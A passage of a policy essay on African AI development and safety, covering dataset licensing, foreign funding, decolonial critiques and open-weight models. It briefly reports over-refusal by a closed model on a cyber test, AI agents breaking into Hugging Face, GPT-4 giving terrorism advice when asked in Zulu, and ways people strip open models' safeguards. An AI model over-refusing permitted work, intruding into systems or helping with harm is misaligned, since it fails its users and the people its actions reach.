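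Standard open licences offer everyone the same terms. Under CC0, the most permissive, the makers of a dataset give up their rights so that anyone can use it for any purpose. *It's the NOODL License* (Okorie, 2025) explains that NOODL instead sets different terms for users in developing and developed countries. It also obliges some users to share the benefits. The choice of licence would affect the Dholuo recordings roughly as follows.

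| | CC0 | NOODL |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse? | Each speaker, before recording; nobody after release | Each speaker, before recording; afterwards the licence holder can object to uses that break the terms |
| Who gets paid? | Speakers and collectors, if the project pays them | The same people, plus the source community where a user owes it a benefit |
| Who controls reuse? | Nobody | Whoever holds the rights in the dataset |

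An individual speaker gains little from the change. She can decline to take part under either licence, but once she agrees, control passes to the rights holder, often a university or research project. Melissa Omino, who co-wrote an article on the licence with Okorie, distinguishes the communities that keep a language alive from those that turn it into data. She argues for community ownership, not just consent, according to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*.

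Community ownership requires someone to act for the community, though, and millions of Luo speakers will not agree about everything. The Carnegie Endowment studied three African language projects, including one that collects Kenyan languages, and described communities whose interests often conflict. Even if a licence specifies that Luo speakers should benefit, someone must still decide whether the money should go to the speakers, a school or a cultural association.

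NOODL is also hard to enforce, so it is most useful with companies that want to follow the rules. If the company trains on the recordings without permission, somebody has to notice, prove it and pay for a lawyer. Some countries' copyright laws also allow companies to train AI on published material without a licence.

### Where openness and sovereignty pull apart

The main funders of African language data mostly favour openness. In January 2026 the Masakhane African Languages Hub invited bids to create datasets for 50 languages, with support from Google.org, the Gates Foundation, IDRC and the FCDO, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa’s digital language gap* reports that bidders had to explain how they would share the data. Another Hub scheme, with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft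 and Google.org, funds "open language resources" and received more than 800 applications in one round.

The case for open data is strong. A start-up in Kisumu with no money for data collection can build a Dholuo app much sooner if the recordings are free. Languages that companies ignore may also need open data to appear in major AI products at all. Devex reports that the Gates Foundation has talked to Microsoft, OpenAI and Google about covering more languages.

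But even with equal access, Google and Microsoft benefit more from a free dataset than the people who recorded it, who usually lack the computing power and customers to make money from it. NOODL's separate terms are a sensible response, since they are easier for the start-up in Kisumu than for a company in California. They also create new disputes, such as whether the Nairobi office of an American company counts as a user in a developing country.

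A company can also avoid NOODL by using an open alternative. Google and African research institutions have released WAXAL, an openly accessible speech dataset in 21 African languages, according to TechTrendsKE's *Google and African Partners Launch WAXAL to Map 21 Languages*. A community that charges for its data will have less bargaining power once similar recordings are free.

Karuri-Sebina and colleagues leave the same tension unresolved, calling for data sovereignty and recommending open licences in a single paragraph. Open licences can be right for rainfall records and data sovereignty for recordings of traditional healers, but someone has to decide which applies to a given dataset.

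Many projects have not yet reached this choice. Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026), in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, analysed 249 African language projects, found that many datasets lack licensing documents, and put 144 of the projects at medium legal risk. The lack of a clear licence deters careful users but doesn't stop careless ones from taking what they like. Clearer licensing documents would be an easy improvement whichever side one takes.

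### Foreign money and local leadership

AI4D wants African countries to rely less on outsiders, but it relies on foreign governments for money. Mohamed and colleagues, who anticipated this problem, see clear benefits in international support for local AI but point out that the organisations providing it are still based "within metropoles", the old centres of power. Data & Society's *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa* goes further and presents AI ecosystems that Africans own and control as the route to lasting progress.

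AI4D's answer is local leadership. IDRC says the programme enables experts in developing countries to "design and lead" solutions to their own problems. Individual projects provide evidence for this. African universities run the laboratories, African researchers wrote the foresight scenarios, and CIPIT helped create a licence that departs from the open terms Western funders usually prefer. It would be unfair to say these people are carrying out a plan from Ottawa or London.

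IDRC and the FCDO control the programme as a whole. IDRC chooses the grantees, and both funders decide what counts as success and can end the funding. Local leadership gives African researchers control over their work but not over the budget, so it reduces their dependence on foreign expertise much more than their dependence on foreign money.

Cuts in British aid could leave African researchers more dependent on the technology companies that Birhane criticises, since those companies are the most obvious replacement if governments withdraw. Google.org has already given the Masakhane hub $3 million, according to Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*. Karuri-Sebina, Mlambo and colleagues (2025) warn that Africa could become a consumer of AI and a supplier of raw data, and losing public funders would make that more likely.

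The best argument for accepting foreign money is that graduates who learn to build speech models keep that skill when a programme ends, though they may lose their salaries and access to computers. A good test of AI4D's answer would be how much of the laboratories' income comes from African governments, universities and customers by 2029.

### The decolonial charge against AI safety

Decolonial critics also object to how AI safety researchers choose their problems. In 2020 Mohamed and colleagues asked whose values an "aligned" system would follow, and wanted researchers to discuss social safety alongside technical safety. According to the University of Cape Town, Adams connects warnings about existential risk with the struggle between the United States and China to control AI. She may be right that governments use such warnings for their own ends, but that doesn't affect whether the risk is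 real.

Silva (2026), writing with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, makes the most detailed version of the charge in *Whose Safety?*. The paper argues that safety researchers claim to protect humanity while leaving out harm to Black people. Its theory comes from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he were the whole human race.

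To test this, Silva and Oduro collected the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model picked out 8,374 possible safety or ethics papers. A second pass confirmed 6,408 of them and recorded their methods, the harms they mention and how they treat race. The researchers then checked samples of the results against a different model's labels, and one researcher reviewed the disagreements.

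Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Only 11 per cent of them mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

The definitions explain part of this gap. Silva and Oduro count research on social bias in language models as ethics unless it is mainly about the safety of frontier models, which excludes most papers about racial bias from the safety group. They acknowledge this and offer other measures, the most useful of which is vocabulary. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in safety terms. Even papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English call this an ethics problem. This is a blind spot, because safety researchers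 ought to know when their own tools hurt people.

The sample represents frontier AI safety poorly because it leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears. Only 28 of the safety papers mainly concern control, deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. If the sample were representative, it would mean that safety researchers neglect catastrophic risk almost as badly as they neglect race. The sample also covers only abstracts, so it misses anything that appears only in the body of a paper.

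The figures show that two research communities work on different problems, but not why. Silva and Oduro blame the safety movement's intellectual roots, which they trace to eugenics, but counting abstracts cannot test that explanation against the simpler one that specialists publish with other specialists. They also did not set out to measure attention to Africa. Their closest figure is that only 42 of 4,226 ethics papers are mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives. On this evidence, African researchers who find the safety field too narrow would not find much more of their own agenda in AI ethics.

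## Whether development priorities and frontier safety conflict

Most disputes between development priorities and frontier safety are practical, in that the two compete for the same budgets, committee seats and space in regulations. The dispute over open-weight models comes close to a conflict in principle, where pursuing one goal would mean giving up the other however much money there was.

### Attention and money

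The most common complaint is that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes ordinary readers less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how much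 they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it slightly. One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

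This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines do not distract American and British readers, but it shows almost nothing about funders or African governments. A reader can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a ministry with one AI specialist has to decide what she works on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

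In Africa, development seems to crowd out safety more than safety crowds out development. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* notes that AI funding on the continent goes mainly to health, farming and education. AI4D, whose indicators leave out catastrophic risk, fits this pattern. But the essay also suggests that African safety researchers seek development money by showing how AI failures would damage, for example, an education project. If they succeed and the total budget stays the same, another project will get less money, which is the kind of competition critics fear.

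According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), AI policy researcher Chinasa Okolo argued at a roundtable in February 2026 that hospitals, teachers' pay and a reliable electricity grid would solve many problems better than AI. If she is right, AI projects for development need to justify their cost just as much as safety research does.

### What African governments emphasise

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied how African governments present AI in public. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten states and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They also read the national strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union's continental strategy. They coded the documents by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, and judged how specific each strategy was about implementation.

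Their study divides safety risks into proximate and structural ones. Proximate risks are near-term harms from deployed systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural risks are longer-term and include concentrated power, weaker democratic accountability, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced AI that pursues goals harmful to people.

The emphasis on development is high in all 14 strategies, and in the public statements of every government except Morocco's, where it is medium. Nigeria links AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety varies much more:

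| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in statements | Approach in statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya, African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
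| Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Uganda | Not coded | Low | Development champion |
| Senegal, Egypt, Benin, Mauritania | Low | Not coded | Not coded |

When governments discuss risk, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of structural risks, although Morocco went further than the others in discussing the dangers of advanced AI.

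One explanation is that safety is a luxury that governments will take up after dealing with failing hospitals and power cuts. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation and surveillance are already here, that dependence is growing and will be hard to undo, and that technology companies influence what governments treat as urgent. Their reply is strong for disinformation but weaker for misaligned AI, since a poor country would benefit from a solution found elsewhere and has good reason to leave the work to richer ones.

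The sample is small and the ratings are subjective. Iluobe and Selvan do not report a check between coders, so another reader might rate Nigeria or Senegal quite differently. A single safety score covers both proximate and structural risks, so the main finding rests on their general reading of the documents, not a count. Eight of the 14 strategies score medium or higher for safety, so "comparatively little attention" seems too harsh a verdict on them. Iluobe and Selvan also do not compare these strategies with those of other regions, and governments everywhere write AI strategies largely to promote AI.

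The structural category combines dependence and concentrated power, both central to the decolonial critique, with misaligned AI, a frontier safety concern. Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and platform power. Both sound structural by the study's definition, yet Iluobe and Selvan mention them as examples of attention to proximate risks. The study therefore cannot show whether a government that worries about dependence also worries about loss of control. If the broad pattern is right, though, governments' enthusiasm for adopting AI is a bigger obstacle to decolonial critics and frontier safety researchers than the two groups are to each other.

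### Model risks and deployment risks

The dispute over rules is about what safety institutes should measure. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use it and include discrimination, surveillance and decisions that people cannot challenge. She considers frontier concerns legitimate but thinks international safety work measures them at the expense of deployment risks.

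Orembo is right that a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in use. A medical translation model may fail in a language nobody tested, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has described translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. A safety institute could find that fault by testing the model. But testing can't give people the right to refuse a digital identity scheme or appeal against an automated welfare decision, two of her other examples. Those problems need legislatures, courts and regulators, and a small technical institute can reasonably leave them to those bodies.

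Orembo's stronger point is that a transparency report is useful where journalists, courts and data protection authorities can act on it. A government that copies the reporting requirement without having those institutions may gain little beyond the report itself.

### Whether safety tests transfer

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, connect model risks with deployment risks. Several of them work at the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, and one received FCDO and IDRC support for his contribution. They share frontier safety's interest in severe harm, which they define as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage equal to 5 per cent of a country's GDP. They count a harm only if it is sudden and would not have happened without frontier AI.

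The proposed economic threshold of 5 per cent of a country's annual output is a useful change. Anthropic and OpenAI set theirs at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output, but Kenya's annual output is only about $130 billion. The 5 per cent threshold would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa. However, a $40 million loss in São Tomé would then count as severe while a $150 billion loss in Britain would not. Developers could avoid this odd result by using an absolute threshold as well as a relative one.

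Tests may transfer badly because they examine a model apart from the clinic, power grid or ministry that will use it. Ireri and colleagues point out that only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, below the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. An error that a second doctor would catch in London might go unnoticed in a clinic with one nurse, and a person responsible for stopping an AI agent cannot do so if the internet connection fails. These questions are practical because the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that they would put AI tools into 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

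Ireri and colleagues give good reasons to expect poor transfer, but they did not test any models, so Iluobe and Selvan go too far in writing that they "show" it. The direct evidence is mostly about language. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, mention that GPT-4, now an old model, gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu.

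Newer work makes such failures easier to find. In July 2026 the data-science platform Zindi and the mobile industry body GSMA released 4,216 validated tests in eight African languages, according to Tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. The tests came from more than 42,000 attempts to make an AI model misbehave. *AfriGuard* (2026) lists ten categories of unsafe content, based partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and partly on the 2025 African white paper. In this work, frontier safety methods suit African priorities well, although such tests cannot detect power cuts or missing staff.

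Ireri and colleagues largely agree with frontier safety researchers about loss of control. Training can give a model the wrong goal in the same ways in Africa as elsewhere. African conditions may expose a hidden fault because they differ from the training data, but they do not create a separate kind of misalignment. African researchers therefore do not need to start alignment research afresh, and researchers elsewhere have good reason to want African test cases.

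Cost limits how much of this work African institutions can do. Ireri and colleagues estimate that hardware for the largest open-weight models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, compared with $4,500 to $9,000 for a mid-sized model. Their estimate for closed models seems too high. They write that a project needing 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that companies charge for) could cost $6,000 a month, but at their own minimum price of $10 per million output tokens it would cost $500.

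### The dispute over open-weight models

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of open-weight models: more people can use them, users can customise them, users can adapt and run them locally, their developers cannot withdraw them, and their developers cannot monitor their use. Local developers value the same properties that frontier safety researchers see as risks.

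A Kenyan health company that wants a chatbot that speaks Dholuo could train an open-weight model on Dholuo data, keep patients' records on its own computers, and continue using the model if the developer changes its prices or closes down. The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar case for adapting the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computer scientist, told China Daily (2026) that the main advantage of Chinese open-weight models is control. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in promoting these models, but Nderu's point applies equally to American open-weight models.

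Someone with worse intentions can use the same freedom to remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people can retrain an open-weight model for harmful tasks, delete the code that blocks misuse, or undo its safety training. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The research group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, was only a few months behind the best closed models on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

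African safety researchers have reason to worry about both the misuse of open models and restrictions on access to them. Segun and colleagues warn about armed groups using open-source AI, but they also want an African institute to test locally developed models, many of which will probably start from open weights. Brookings adds that open access does not end dependence, because foreign companies still decide what to release and running a model takes expensive hardware. An Nvidia A100 graphics processor cost about 75 per cent of Kenya's GDP per person. In one survey of African data scientists, 1 per cent had graphics processors on site, 4 per cent paid for them in the cloud, and the rest used ordinary laptops or free services.

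These costs narrow the conflict in practice, since most African developers can afford to run only smaller models, which are usually not the ones that frontier safety researchers fear most. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be. This would probably not affect the Dholuo chatbot. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes as a more robust protection against misuse. A chatbot for patients would be almost as useful without training data on how to make pathogens more infectious.

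Tiered release still requires someone to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. If only American, British and Chinese institutions make that decision, African developers could lose access under rules they had no part in writing. Better representation could settle this dispute over who decides. For the most dangerous models, the conflict is one of principle, because a developer cannot give a Kenyan hospital a permanent copy and keep the ability to take it back.

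### Why frontier risk matters to Africa

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that poorer countries have more to lose from advanced AI and should try to influence it now. They describe six dangers:

- Companies may automate work that they now send abroad.
- Armed conflicts may become more destructive.
- Authoritarian governments may become harder to remove.
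- AI may manipulate people more effectively, particularly where trust in technology is high and education levels are low.
- Western culture may become still more dominant.
- Misaligned AI may cause mass death or even human extinction.

Nearly all of these are larger versions of problems that AI4D's researchers or decolonial critics already study. Only the danger from misaligned AI is specific to frontier safety. The argument can therefore persuade even someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control, so it suits African ministries better than one based on extinction alone.

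Abungu and colleagues think domestic rules will not be enough, because people can reach a blocked AI service through a virtual private network, the data centres may be abroad, and regulators lack money and expertise. They recommend expert groups on highly capable AI, and coalitions that put pressure on AI companies and Western governments. An earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), considered how countries in the Global South could influence the governance of catastrophic risk.

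It is less clear why an AI company would listen to such a coalition. Kenya's special envoy on technology gave a partial answer at the 2026 roundtable, saying that companies want African customers, so governments can demand safety benchmarks and audits when they buy AI systems. A group of governments buying together would have much more leverage than Kenya alone.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showing that a developer's failures can affect people who had no say in its decisions. Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI had traced its source, according to *When artificial intelligence models begin to ‘steal’, Africa must pause and think*, a commentary in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen. The commentary argues that African countries relying on foreign models also import weaknesses that nobody has told them about. The break-in was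 not a catastrophe, but an African health ministry with few security staff would probably find a similar attack harder to handle.

Wiaterek and colleagues want the Africa AI Council, a body set up by the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa, to convene a working group on AI safety and security and then create a permanent task force. A regional team could start sooner than dozens of national ones and would need fewer experts. They present this as a form of sovereignty, since a continent that can test AI itself depends less on what foreign companies and governments choose to disclose. AI4D makes much the same case for local expertise, so on this point development priorities and frontier safety support each other.

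Wiaterek and colleagues expect the council to avoid heavy regulation, which makes it an odd place for a safety body. They also describe Africa as excluded from the international network of AI safety institutes, although Kenya is a member. Orembo would put a regional institute under the African Union, and the 2025 white paper proposes another, so several plans now overlap, and there are few people to staff them.

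The agreement among these papers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from one small group of researchers. Abungu helped write the 2024 paper, the regional proposal, the study of safety tests and the 2025 white paper. Okolo co-wrote the regional proposal and the study of safety tests, and Iluobe and Selvan thank her for comments on their paper. The overlap does not make their arguments wrong, but more support from African ministries or development economists would be persuasive.

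### Weighing present and future harm

Even with enough money and seats, people would still disagree about how to weigh present harm against a much larger harm that may never happen. One response is that the two are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can magnify existential risks. Iluobe and Selvan give the example of disinformation, which can weaken democratic oversight and make it easier for a few people to seize power.

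This is a good reason for frontier safety researchers to care about Kenyan elections. But on this reasoning, present harms matter because of their effect on something else, and many have no such effect. A mistranslated prescription could kill a patient in Kisumu without making human extinction any more likely, and AI4D would still have strong reason to prevent it.

Kenya's envoy accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI, but said that the existential threats to Africa are to democracy, social harmony and human agency. This division of labour is sensible for a country with few specialists, and it does not require dismissing catastrophic risk. Abungu and colleagues point out that many ethnic communities in the Global South have traditions of caring for future generations, so concern for the distant future is not only Western.

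Suppose the Cape Town hub could hire one more researcher, to work either on abusive deepfakes or on whether AI models refuse to help with biological weapons when asked in Hausa. The choice should depend on how many people each project could protect, how likely each harm is, and who else is working on it. Companies and safety institutes already test for biological misuse, but mostly in English, so the Hausa project might add more than the amount of existing work suggests.
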